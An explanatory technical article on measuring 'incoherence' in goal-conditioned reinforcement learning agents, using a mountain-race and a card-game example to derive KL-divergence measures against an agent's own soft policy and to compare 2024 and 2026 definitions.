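# Measuring incoherence: how far an agent's policy departs from the policy its own value estimates imply

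## What problem was the measure made to describe?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act to collect reward. In this field, incoherence is a mismatch between the choice an agent makes now and the choices it will make later. An incoherent agent picks its next move as if someone less capable were going to make all the moves after it. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) measures this mismatch by comparing how an agent acts with how it would act if it followed its own estimates of success.

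The mismatch is typical of agents built from predictive models, which learn from recorded behaviour which action tends to come next. To turn such a model into an agent, one tells it that the attempt ended well and carries out the action it then predicts as likely. This method takes little work and often succeeds. Some definitions and an example about a mountain race will show where it fails.

### The decision process and the race

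The formal setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, a task with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on s and a. The transitions are deterministic if every action in every state leads to exactly one next state, and random otherwise.

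A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each action under the policy and of each transition under the transition rule.

In Karwowski and Douglas's example, a runner starts at a fork. One trail climbs to a ridge and the other drops into a forest, and each forks again. On the ridge, the upper path leads quickly to the finish and the lower one ends in a chasm. In the forest, both paths reach the finish, but slowly. A quick finish always counts as a success, a slow finish counts as one with probability 3/4, and a fall never does. The runner always ends up on the trail it chose.

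If the runner tosses a fair coin at every fork, each of the four trajectories has probability 1/4, and the overall chance of success is (1 + 0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/4 = 0.625. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state, counted here separately for each time step. For the coin-tossing runner, the starting fork has probability 1 at step one, and the ridge and the forest each have probability 1/2 at step two.

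### Reading a reward as a chance of success

The race comes with success chances, but most tasks in reinforcement learning come with rewards instead. The standard translation treats a reward r of zero or less as a success chance of exp(r). A reward of 0 means certain success, a reward of log(3/4), or about −0.29, means a chance of 3/4, and a reward of minus infinity means no chance. Positive rewards are excluded because they would give a "chance" above 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that this restriction is minor, because subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward doesn't change the problem.

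The exponential is convenient because adding rewards then corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If a trajectory has total reward R, the probability that every step counts as a success is exp(R). A policy's success probability is the average of exp(R) over the trajectories it produces, and its expected reward, J, is the average of R over the same trajectories.

These two averages are easy to confuse, but they can rank policies differently. A runner who always takes the forest trail succeeds with probability 0.75 and has a J of about −0.29. A runner who takes the ridge and turns the wrong way once in a hundred races succeeds with probability 0.99 but has a J of minus infinity, because any possible fall contributes minus infinity to the average. When neither the policy nor the environment involves any chance, J is the logarithm of the success probability and the two rankings agree.

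### Acting on a prediction

Once success is an event with a probability, choosing an action becomes a matter of conditional probability. This is the idea behind control as inference, the approach that Levine's tutorial reviews. One begins with a prior: the action probabilities a predictive model has learned before anyone conditions it on success. One then supposes that every remaining step succeeds, and applies Bayes' rule:

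π(a|s) = prior(a|s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The result is the goal-conditioned policy, which shifts the prior's weight towards actions that more often precede success. To find P(success | s, a), one works backwards from the last step, where the reward determines it directly. At each earlier step, one averages over the possible next states and the actions the agent might take there. The problem arises because the average over actions uses weights from the prior.

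Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Decision Transformer* that a sequence model trained on enough recordings can produce the conditional probabilities without anyone running this calculation explicitly. They trained a GPT-style network on recorded play in which each state came with its return-to-go, the sum of rewards still to come in that recording. At run time, the user enters a desired return and the network predicts an action. The program then subtracts the reward earned from the desired return, and the network predicts the next action. After training only on random walks through a graph, the network could produce shortest paths. On three of four Atari games, a network trained on 1% of a standard dataset was competitive with a leading method that learns explicit value estimates.

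The method has spread widely in the five years since those results. One later version, according to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), is the now routine practice of sampling many answers from a language model, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the fine-tuned model approximates the goal-conditioned policy.

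In the race example, with the coin-tossing runner as the prior, about 400 of 800 recorded runs would go by the ridge, and half of those would take the upper path and succeed. The other 400 would go through the forest, and 300 of them would succeed. Of the 500 successes, 200 went by the ridge, so the goal-conditioned policy takes the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6.

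Every successful ridge run took the upper path at the second fork, so a goal-conditioned runner that reaches the ridge takes the upper path with probability 1 and cannot fail. It still prefers the forest, where it fails a quarter of the time.

Measuring this requires two more tools. The softmax is a common way to turn scores into probabilities, and the Bayes formula with a uniform prior is a special case of it. Given a score x for each option, the softmax at temperature δ assigns each option a probability proportional to exp(x/δ). If the scores are the logarithms of the two success chances, log(1/2) and log(3/4), then at temperature 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm and the probabilities are again 0.4 and 0.6. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.31 and 0.69, and at 0.1 they are 0.02 and 0.98. Lower temperatures favour the best-scoring option more strongly, while very high temperatures bring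 the split close to even.

The other tool, the KL divergence, compares two distributions. The divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)), with x drawn from P, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite whenever P allows an outcome that Q rules out. It is not symmetric. At the ridge fork, the goal-conditioned policy always takes the upper path, while the prior takes it half the time. The divergence from the policy to the prior is therefore log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the divergence from the prior to the policy is infinite because the policy never takes the lower path. Incoherence is a KL divergence from an agent's policy to the softmax policy that its own future success chances imply.

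### Two questions

Karwowski and Douglas trace the runner's odd preference to a confusion between two questions. Which action leads to success if later choices follow the prior? And which leads to success if later choices follow the very policy that the agent is going to use? Goal conditioning answers the question about the prior. Anyone who deploys the result as an agent needed the answer about the policy. In the race the two come apart:

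| First turn | Success chance if later choices follow the prior | Success chance if later choices follow the goal-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1/2 | 1 |
| Forest | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Changing the runner's policy one fork at a time shows where the harm comes from. Conditioning only the second fork, and leaving the first to a coin toss, gives a success probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. Conditioning the first fork as well lowers it to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. Favouring the forest would help a runner who will toss a coin at the second fork, raising the probability from 0.625 to 0.65, but it hurts this runner, whose second choice has also changed. The best policy, ridge and then up, always succeeds.

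Russo proved that when success is a yes-or-no event and the conditioning is exact, the goal-conditioned policy does at least as well as the prior from every state. A forecast that uses the prior can therefore err only by understating the agent's chance of success. In this sense, the agent acts as if a less capable successor will take over.

Understating the options' chances of success does harm when it lowers some chances by a larger factor than others. If it lowered them all by the same factor, that factor would cancel in Bayes' rule. The understatement is greatest for options that succeed only if the agent follows them up well. Here it halves the ridge's chance of success and leaves the forest's unchanged.

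One can dispute whether this counts as a failure. Russo treats conditioning on success as a cautious way to improve a policy, not as a way to reach the optimum, and by that standard the race is a success because 0.625 became 0.85. The disagreement is mostly about what one expected of the policy. The two questions need not have the same answer yet if the goal-conditioned policy is one update in a longer process, but they do need to if somebody releases it as a finished agent and assumes that it picks whatever best serves the goal.

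### Three cards, and why better prediction does not help

Two years earlier, the workshop paper *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) named the problem "predictor-policy incoherence" and illustrated it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player lays down a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

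Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond and half the time after opening with a heart. A model trained on such players' games and then conditioned on winning opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though after that opening it would always play the other two diamonds.

The effect grows with the length of the plan. If the game is extended to ten rounds, with ten diamonds needed to win, a random player who opens with a diamond wins once in 512 games. The conditioned model then opens with a diamond about once in 257 games. Each additional correct move that a plan requires roughly halves the chance that the model starts the plan, however reliably the agent would have made that move. Douglas and colleagues describe the resulting agents as overly conservative because they avoid strategies that need several good moves in succession.

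When an agent's behavior fits poorly with what the user requested, the trained model is sometimes at fault. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) starts from findings that trained networks often make too little use of the return they are given, which causes this kind of mismatch. The paper treats the problem as a defect of the trained model, and better training can in principle fix it.

Incoherence is different, because the model in the card game is correct. Two thirds of the winning random players did open with a heart. Likewise, exactly 0.4 of the successful runs in the race went by the ridge, and training a larger network on more recordings of the same runners would only bring its estimate closer to 0.4. The error comes from using a correct statement about the recorded runners to steer a different runner.

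Adding a few experts may not fix the problem. Suppose one runner in ten always takes the ridge and turns correctly, and the other nine toss coins. Then 55% of runs go by the ridge, and 59% of those succeed, compared with 75% of runs through the forest. A model that fits this population perfectly and is conditioned on success takes the ridge with probability 0.49. The ridge becomes the more likely choice only when experts make up more than a ninth of the runners.

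Douglas and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of identity. In data from many agents, an action is evidence about who is acting. If bunglers are common, an ambitious opening that both experts and bunglers play probably comes from a bungler. That inference no longer applies when the model itself produces the opening. Changing the answer takes different data, in particular data from the conditioned agent's own attempts, so retraining is the natural remedy to try.

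### Delusions about the past

Douglas and colleagues presented incoherence as closely related to auto-suggestive delusion, a problem that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind had named and analysed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In that paper's smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

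In those records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it has no grounds for preferring either one, so it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. This happens because the model treats its own random pick as evidence of where the prize is, as if the informed expert had made it.

Ortega and colleagues correct this delusion by treating the agent's own actions as interventions, in the sense used in the study of causation. An intervention affects later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. They add that conditioning on a goal can produce the same delusion. If a hidden fact influences whether the goal comes about, conditioning on the goal leads the agent to an unjustified conclusion about that fact.

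In both delusion and incoherence, a model treats its own action as evidence of something the action does not indicate. The error in delusion is about the past, a hidden fact about the environment, while the error in incoherence is about the future, the policy that will make the remaining choices. The errors in the two examples also go in opposite directions, since the deluded box-opener is too sure of the prize and the runner rates the ridge too low.

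Intervening on actions instead of conditioning on them fixes the box problem but not the race. The runner sees its whole situation, and there is no hidden expert knowledge behind the coin-tossing prior, so conditioning and intervening on the turn to the ridge both give a 1/2 chance of success. Fixing the race requires a different assumption about who makes the second turn.

### Mistaking luck for skill

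The best-known criticism of return-conditioned agents is a separate one about random environments. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game in which the player makes a single choice among three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two give random rewards that are negative on average, and one of these gives 1 about half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded players chose each action equally often.

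An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 imitates the records that earned it, and a third of those are gambles that happened to win. The agent therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, when it could get 1 for certain. More data does not change this. As Paster and colleagues explain, the gamble always wins in the selected records but not in the actual game. A Decision Transformer they trained on the game averaged −0.02, while a method that learns values reached 1.

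*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows how far return conditioning can depart from the best policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of exactly 1 always takes the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, even though its expected reward is just 0.1. The paper proves that return conditioning comes close to the best policy when the environment is nearly deterministic, the user requests the right return, and that return occurs often enough in the data. Methods that learn values step by step work under weaker conditions.

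Later research has not overturned the limits, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents them as settled. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repeating the conditioning many times. They proved that the agent behaves near-optimally when the environment is close to deterministic, and found that elsewhere a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make its success rate change abruptly.

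Levine had described the same flaw in terms of control as inference. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's outcomes as well as the agent's actions, so the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over chance. An action with one very good possible outcome then looks good even if its other outcomes are terrible.

Karwowski and Douglas suggest that incoherence is a structural account of this same issue, since in both cases the calculation assumes a future that will not happen. That stretches the concept too far, because each failure can occur without the other. The gambling game has only one decision, so the two questions about later choices have the same answer, but the agent still goes wrong because it misjudges the environment. On the ridge, the agent has many later choices and luck plays no part, and it goes wrong because it misjudges itself.

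Russo's analysis supports keeping them apart. He argues that luck does harm when the event one conditions on is a poor stand-in for what one wants, as "reward of exactly 1" is for "high average reward". If a trajectory's probability of counting as a success instead matches its return on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a return of 0.9 counts as a success with probability 0.9, then exact conditioning never lowers the average return.

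This does not contradict *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), which showed that imitating past outcomes need not improve a policy. Russo notes that Eysenbach and colleagues also found an improvement with a single goal. The mountain race has a single goal and a faithful label. It meets every condition for being safe from luck, but the runner still avoids the ridge.

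Under Russo's conditions, only excessive caution remains, and not all of that is incoherence either. In his example, an agent chooses once between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on success changes an even split between the options to 0.495 and 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Again, the agent has no later choices to misjudge. The gain is small because the two options differ too little for a record of successes to be much evidence of which is better.

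The ridge problem appears in the older literature under another heading. To show how much data return conditioning can require, Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task whose first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch each correct action earns 1, but the recorded policy takes it only one time in ten. On the worse branch each correct action earns 0.5, and the recorded policy takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires three correct actions on the better branch, with probability 0.1³, or six on the worse branch, with probability 0.5⁶, which is almost sixteen times as large. Conditioning on that return therefore favors the worse branch, only because the recorded policy rarely took the correct action on the better one. Asking for a higher return than the worse branch can give would correct the choice, but in a task of H steps such a return appears in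 at most one recording in 10^(H/2).

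## How is incoherence defined and calculated?

Karwowski and Douglas define an agent's chances of success given its own later choices, and a rule that turns those chances into action probabilities. They measure incoherence as the KL divergence from the agent's actual policy to the policy this rule produces.

### Values under the agent's own policy

The chances come from two quantities, calculated backwards from the last step. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) scores an action and the soft V-value V(s) scores a state. For a policy π,

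Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)], averaging over the next state s′

V(s) = log E[exp Q(s, a)], averaging over actions a drawn from π

At the last step there is no next state, and Q is just the reward.

The formulas are easier to read without the logarithms. The quantity exp Q(s, a) is the probability that this step and every later step succeed if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards, and exp V(s) is the same probability before the agent has picked an action.

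Karwowski and Douglas prove this by induction from the end of the task. At the last step, exp Q equals exp(r), which is defined as the chance that the step succeeds, and averaging over the policy's actions gives the chance for the state. Suppose the claim holds from step t + 1 onwards. At step t, exp(r) is the chance that the current step succeeds, and the average of exp V(s′) is the chance that all later steps succeed. Given the state and action, success at the current step doesn't affect the chance that later steps succeed, so the two chances multiply to give exp Q at step t.

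Levine's tutorial contains almost the same recursion and uses the word "soft" for the same reason. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the value of its best action. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials comes close to that maximum when the values are large and gives a softer version of it when they are small.

The two versions differ in how they average over actions. Levine averages under a fixed prior, assumed uniform because any other prior can be absorbed into the reward. Karwowski and Douglas average under π itself, so the values describe the policy the agent will use. In the mountain race, a fixed coin-tossing prior gives the ridge a success chance of 1/2 for every runner. Averaging under π gives it a chance of 1/2 for the coin-tosser, 0.9 for a runner who turns the right way nine times in ten, and 1 for the goal-conditioned runner.

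For the goal-conditioned runner, V is log 1 = 0 on the ridge and log(3/4), about −0.29, in the forest. The first turn gives no immediate reward, so these are also the Q-values of the two trails. At the start, V is log(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75) = log 0.85, the log of the success probability found earlier.

When transitions are random, soft Q-values still measure the chance of success exactly, but they can greatly overestimate expected reward, which is the optimism Levine warned about. Coherence in the 2026 sense therefore means consistency with the agent's own probability of success.

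### From values to action probabilities

Values do not settle how an agent should act on them. One agent might always take the best action, and another might only lean towards it. Karwowski and Douglas did not want to prescribe the strength of this influence in advance, so they left the rule open as a function f, which takes the Q-values of all the actions in a state and returns a weight for each. They require f to be order-respecting, which means that

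- raising an action's value never lowers its own weight,
- raising an action's value never raises the weight of another action, and
- an action whose value is at least as high as another's gets at least as much weight.

The softmax qualifies at any temperature, as does the rule that puts all the probability on the best action, though ties between actions complicate the second case.

These conditions are weak because none of them requires a strict increase. A rule that ignores the values and weights every action equally also satisfies them, and under that rule the coin-tossing runner is perfectly coherent. Saying that a policy is coherent under some order-respecting rule therefore means little unless the rule is specified.

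Economists use a stricter version of these functions to model people who respond to incentives with some noise. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) sets four requirements for a "regular" response function: every action has positive probability, the probabilities vary continuously with the values, raising an action's value strictly raises its probability, and a better action is strictly more likely than a worse one. These requirements exclude the rule that ignores the values, but they also exclude always taking the best action, which Karwowski and Douglas wanted to allow.

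Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the own soft policy, which is the policy that π's own values imply under f. This policy varies with π because the values do.

For most purposes, Karwowski and Douglas use the softmax with temperature δ, also called the Boltzmann rule, and "incoherence" without qualification refers to this case. The rule gives each action a weight of exp(Q/δ). Because Q is the logarithm of the action's chance of success, this weight equals that chance raised to the power 1/δ. At δ = 1, the agent's own soft policy picks actions in proportion to their chances of success, and at δ = 0.5, in proportion to the squares of those chances.

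The softmax is known in choice theory as the logit rule. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) recounts that Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that irrelevant alternatives make no difference, meaning that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The axiom supports the form of the rule but does not determine the temperature.

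### The calculation in the mountain race

Incoherence, written κ, is the KL divergence from the policy's distribution over trajectories to that of its own soft policy:

κ(π) = E[log(P(trajectory under π) / P(trajectory under the own soft policy))], averaging over trajectories drawn from π

The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and only the action choices matter. The calculation therefore compares the two policies state by state, weighting each state by how often π visits it. A policy is coherent if κ is zero.

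At δ = 1, the goal-conditioned runner's own chance of success is 1 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, so its own soft policy takes the ridge with probability 1/(1 + 3/4) = 4/7 and the forest with probability 3/7. At the ridge fork, that policy always takes the upper path because the lower one has no chance of success. In the forest, it takes each path with probability 1/2 because both have the same chance of success.

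| Trajectory | Goal-conditioned policy | Its own soft policy at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, upper path | 0.4 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| Ridge, lower path | 0 | 0 |
| Forest, upper path | 0.3 | 3/14 ≈ 0.214 |
| Forest, lower path | 0.3 | 3/14 ≈ 0.214 |

The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.7 for the ridge trajectory that occurs and 1.4 for each forest trajectory, so

κ = 0.4 ln 0.7 + 0.6 ln 1.4 ≈ 0.059 nats

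This divergence is small. Someone watching the runner to work out which of the two policies it was following would gain an average of 0.059 nats of evidence per race, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about fifty races.

In the three-card game, the conditioned player always wins after opening with a diamond and wins half the time after a heart. Its soft policy therefore opens with a diamond two thirds of the time, twice as often as the player does. The incoherence is (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23 nats. In the ten-card version, where the conditioned player hardly ever opens with a diamond, the incoherence is 1.07 nats. As the game gets longer, it approaches ln 3, about 1.10, the value for a player who never opens with a diamond.

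### Choosing the temperature

The value of κ depends heavily on δ. For the goal-conditioned runner:

| Temperature δ | Own soft policy's probability of taking the ridge | κ in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.037 |
| towards infinity | towards 0.50 | towards 0.020 |

No temperature brings κ to zero. The runner's own success chance is higher on the ridge, so its soft policy takes the ridge more than half the time at every δ, but the runner takes it only 40% of the time. Karwowski and Douglas use the race to prove that a goal-conditioned policy can be incoherent for every choice of δ. The argument extends to every order-respecting rule, since the third condition gives the ridge at least half the weight. Under any such rule, this runner's incoherence is at least 0.020 nats.

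δ = 1 is preferable in this example because, when the prior is uniform, conditioning on success is a softmax at temperature 1 over the logs of the prior's success chances, 1/2 and 3/4. The runner's own soft policy applies the same softmax to the logs of the runner's chances, 1 and 3/4. The whole 0.059 nats therefore comes from the mistake about who makes the second turn.

With other priors, κ also measures departures unrelated to this mistake. Suppose the recorded runners tossed coins everywhere except in the forest, where they always took the upper path out of habit. The conditioned runner keeps the habit, which is harmless because both forest paths succeed equally often. But every order-respecting rule must give tied actions equal weight, so each visit to the forest adds ln 2 nats. The incoherence at δ = 1 rises from 0.059 to 0.475 nats, and the habit accounts for seven times as much of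 it as the mistake about the ridge.

A single-step task shows the same thing more clearly. Karwowski and Douglas observe that Boltzmann coherence requires an agent to respond softly to values and to take its own later choices into account, and that only the first requirement remains when there is one step. If a player chooses once between a sure success and a 3/4 chance of success, and always takes the sure success, κ at δ = 1 is ln(7/4), or 0.56 nats. The player has no later choices to misjudge, so κ is positive only because the player responds to the values more sharply than the rule does.

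### When incoherence is infinite

The coin-tossing runner has infinite incoherence at every temperature. Its soft policy never takes the lower path on the ridge, because the chance of success there is zero and zero raised to any positive power is zero. But the runner takes that path in a quarter of its races, so the divergence is infinite.

So κ is infinite if the agent ever takes an action with no chance of success when another action has some chance. This holds only when the first chance is exactly zero. If a fall counted as a success one time in a thousand, the coin-tosser's κ at δ = 1 would be 1.40 nats, and at one time in a million it would be 3.13 nats. These tasks are practically the same as the original race, so an infinite κ may reflect how someone specified the rewards as much as how badly the agent behaves.

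The definition also does not cover states where every action is certain to fail, because the weights are then all zero and cannot be scaled to add up to 1. In the three-card game this happens after a diamond followed by a heart, when the player has lost but still has a card to lay. If the environment is deterministic, this rarely matters. Unless success was impossible from the start, an agent can reach such a state only by choosing an action with no chance of success when another had some, which already makes κ infinite. With random transitions, an agent can get there through bad luck, so a convention is needed, such as leaving these states out.

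### What changed from the 2024 definition

Douglas and colleagues had defined incoherence differently. They considered tasks with a single yes-or-no reward at the end, and policies that give every action a positive probability in every state. They wrote G(π) for the policy obtained by conditioning π on success, and added up the divergences from G(π) to π over all states:

κ(π) = Σ KL(G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), summing over all states s

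For the coin-tossing runner, conditioning changes the first turn from an even split to 0.4 and 0.6, which contributes 0.020 nats. On the ridge, conditioning changes an even split to certainty, which contributes ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the forest, it changes nothing. The total is about 0.713 nats, compared with infinity under the 2026 definition.

| | 2024 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
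| Reference policy | π conditioned on success | π's own soft policy |
| Order of the divergence | from the reference policy to π | from π to the reference policy |
| Weighting of states | each state counts once | each state counts as often as π visits it |
| Coin-tossing runner | 0.713 | infinite |
| Goal-conditioned runner | 0.0102 | 0.059 |
| Runner who takes the ridge with probability 4/7 | 0.0098 | 0 |

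(The last runner always takes the upper path on the ridge and tosses a coin in the forest. The 2026 values are for δ = 1. The last two runners never take the lower path on the ridge, so the 2024 definition strictly does not cover them, but its formula still gives a number.)

The new reference policy makes no difference for the coin-tosser, because conditioning its uniform policy on success gives exactly its own soft policy at δ = 1. Its incoherence jumps from 0.713 to infinity because the order of the comparison is reversed. The value was finite before because the coin-tosser has some chance of doing anything the conditioned policy does. Reversing the order makes it infinite, since the coin-tosser sometimes falls and the conditioned policy never does.

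The weighting matters because the old sum counts a state the agent almost never reaches as much as one it always reaches. The old sum also includes states where success is impossible, so conditioning on success is undefined there. The three-card game that introduced the concept contains such a state, so the 2024 formula needs a convention to handle it.

Karwowski and Douglas say they revised the definition to account better for the difference between coherence and optimality. The old definition conflated the two because of how conditioning on success works. It multiplies the probability of each action by that action's chance of success and then rescales, which leaves a policy unchanged only if all the actions it uses in a state have the same chance. A policy that uses every action therefore scores zero only if no choice anywhere in the task affects the chance of success, in which case every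 policy is optimal. In the race, where one path ends in a chasm, no policy that uses every action can score zero. A policy can still score close to zero without being close to optimal. For example, a runner who almost always takes the forest trail, and almost always takes the upper path when on the ridge, scores near zero but succeeds only about three quarters of the time.

The bottom two rows of the table compare a runner that prefers the forest, even though its own chances of success are better on the ridge, with one that chooses between the trails in proportion to its chances on each. The 2024 formula measures how much a policy would still change under further conditioning on success. It gives the two runners nearly the same score because conditioning would raise their probability of taking the ridge by about the same amount, from 0.4 to 0.47 for the first and from 0.57 to 0.64 for the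 second. The 2026 definition distinguishes them and counts the second as fully coherent, although that runner still takes the forest, the slower trail, three times in seven.

### Building a coherent policy backwards

Finding a coherent policy looks circular, since the policy has to match values that depend on the policy. The finite number of steps breaks the circle. Karwowski and Douglas start from any prior, replace it with its own soft policy, replace that with its own soft policy, and so on. In the race at δ = 1, starting from coin tosses, the probabilities develop as follows:

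| | Ridge at the first fork | Upper path on the ridge | Upper path in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After round 1 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After round 2 | 4/7 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After round 3 | 4/7 | 1 | 1/2 |

The values at the last step are the rewards, which do not depend on the policy, so the policy at that step is final after round 1. The values one step earlier depend only on the last step, which no longer changes, so the policy there is final after round 2. In a task with T steps, the whole policy is final after at most T rounds. The procedure is a version of value iteration, a standard method for solving decision processes, that uses f instead of choosing the best action.

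The procedure can finish in fewer rounds than the game has steps. The three-card game has three steps but needs only two rounds. In the first round, the probability of opening with a diamond falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the choices after a diamond become certain. In the second, that probability rises to its final value of 2/3.

In both games, round 1 produces exactly the goal-conditioned policy. With a uniform prior and δ = 1, conditioning a predictive model on success is the first round of this construction. The runner prefers the forest because the process stops after round 1. Longer tasks can need more than two rounds.

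The starting policy does not affect the result, because each round calculates the new probabilities from the values alone. A prior made up of experts who always take the ridge also ends at 4/7 and 3/7. Conditioning on success does depend on the prior, since it multiplies the old probabilities by the success chances. The two procedures agree in the first round here only because the prior is uniform, and they differ from the second round on. After a second conditioning, the goal-conditioned runner would take the ridge with probability 8/17, about 0.47, whereas the backward construction has already reached 4/7.

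## Why do the trajectory form and the visited-state form give the same number?

Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence by comparing whole trajectories, but one can also calculate it by comparing the two policies in each state and weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. Write π′ for the agent's own soft policy and d_t(s) for the probability that π is in state s at step t. Then

κ(π) = Σ_t Σ_s d_t(s) × KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s))

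Karwowski and Douglas call this correspondence well known and do not prove it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models from feedback on whole conversations, gives a line-by-line proof. The correspondence holds for any two policies, whether or not one is the soft policy of the other.

### The proof

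When one divides the probability of a trajectory ξ under π by its probability under π′, the starting-state and transition probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

P_π(ξ) / P_π′(ξ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π′(a_t|s_t)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per step:

log(P_π(ξ) / P_π′(ξ)) = Σ_t log(π(a_t|s_t) / π′(a_t|s_t))

The trajectory divergence is the average of this sum over trajectories drawn from π. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other, so we can average each step separately.

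Now take a single step t and group the trajectories by their state at that step. In state s, the agent picks action a with probability π(a|s), whatever happened earlier. The average log-ratio within the group is therefore

Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π′(a|s))

which is KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)) by definition. The group for state s has probability d_t(s). Weighting the groups by these probabilities and adding up the steps gives the visited-state form. If π ever takes an action that π′ rules out, in a state that π visits, both forms are infinite.

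### Checking it on the race

For the goal-conditioned runner and its own soft policy at δ = 1, three trajectories are possible. Their log-ratios split by fork as follows:

| Trajectory | Goal-conditioned policy | Own soft policy | Log-ratio at the first fork | Log-ratio at the second fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, upper path | 0.4 | 4/7 | −0.357 | 0 |
| Forest, upper path | 0.3 | 3/14 | 0.336 | 0 |
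| Forest, lower path | 0.3 | 3/14 | 0.336 | 0 |

Averaging the log-ratios over trajectories gives the 0.059 nats found earlier. In the visited-state form, the first fork has weight 1 and a divergence of 0.059 nats. The two policies agree on the ridge and in the forest, so those states add nothing and the total is again 0.059 nats.

This check is rather easy because only one fork contributes, so comparing the goal-conditioned runner with the coin-tosser is a better test. The coin-tosser gives every trajectory probability 1/4, so the trajectory form is 0.4 ln 1.6 + 0.6 ln 1.2 = 0.297. In the visited-state form, the first fork contributes 0.020, the ridge contributes 0.277 (its weight of 0.4 times its divergence of ln 2, or 0.693), and the forest contributes nothing. The total is again 0.297.

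Karwowski and Douglas number the steps of a trajectory from 0 but start their sum over states at step 1. As written, the sum leaves out the first fork and gives the goal-conditioned runner an incoherence of zero, so it has to start at step 0.

### When the proof applies

The cancellation requires both policies to face the same starting states and the same transitions. Suppose a game has only one possible action, after which a fair coin toss decides whether the player wins. Every player behaves identically, so the divergence between policies is zero in every state. But the trajectory divergence of won games from all games is ln 2, because the won games include only winning tosses.

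This matters for goal conditioning, because lucky transitions are more common in successful recordings than in the environment as a whole. Karwowski and Douglas prove that when transitions are deterministic, conditioning whole trajectories on success gives the same distribution as conditioning each action in turn. When transitions are random, the two distributions can differ. The trajectories in κ are therefore those that each policy would produce in the real environment, not a selection of successful recordings.

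The proof also requires each policy to depend only on the current state. Suppose two players each call heads or tails twice, in a game whose state records only the number of calls made. The first player calls at random and then repeats that call, while the second makes two independent random calls. Both players call heads half the time at each step, so comparing them state by state gives zero. Their trajectories differ by ln 2, because the first player's two calls always match. If the state also includes the earlier calls, the state-by-state comparison gives ln 2 as well, all of it from the second call.

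Language models meet this condition easily. In Lang and colleagues' setting, the state can be the whole conversation so far, and the user's replies are part of the environment. These replies cancel in the log-ratio as long as the user would respond the same way to the same conversation under both policies. The same argument works token by token, with each token as an action and the preceding text as the state.

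Lang and colleagues also assume that states at different steps are distinct. This matters for incoherence because an agent's chance of success from a given position usually depends on how many steps remain, so its own soft policy can change over time even if its actual policy does not. Including the step number in the state accounts for this change.

Finally, the number of steps must be finite, because otherwise the sum may be infinite. Two policies that differ by 0.01 nats at every step differ by 1 nat over 100 steps and by an infinite amount over an endless trajectory.

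### Sampling rollouts and locating the incoherence

The trajectory form lets us estimate κ by running the agent many times, adding up the log-ratios of the actions it took in each run, and averaging these sums over the runs. We don't need to know the transition probabilities, because they have cancelled.

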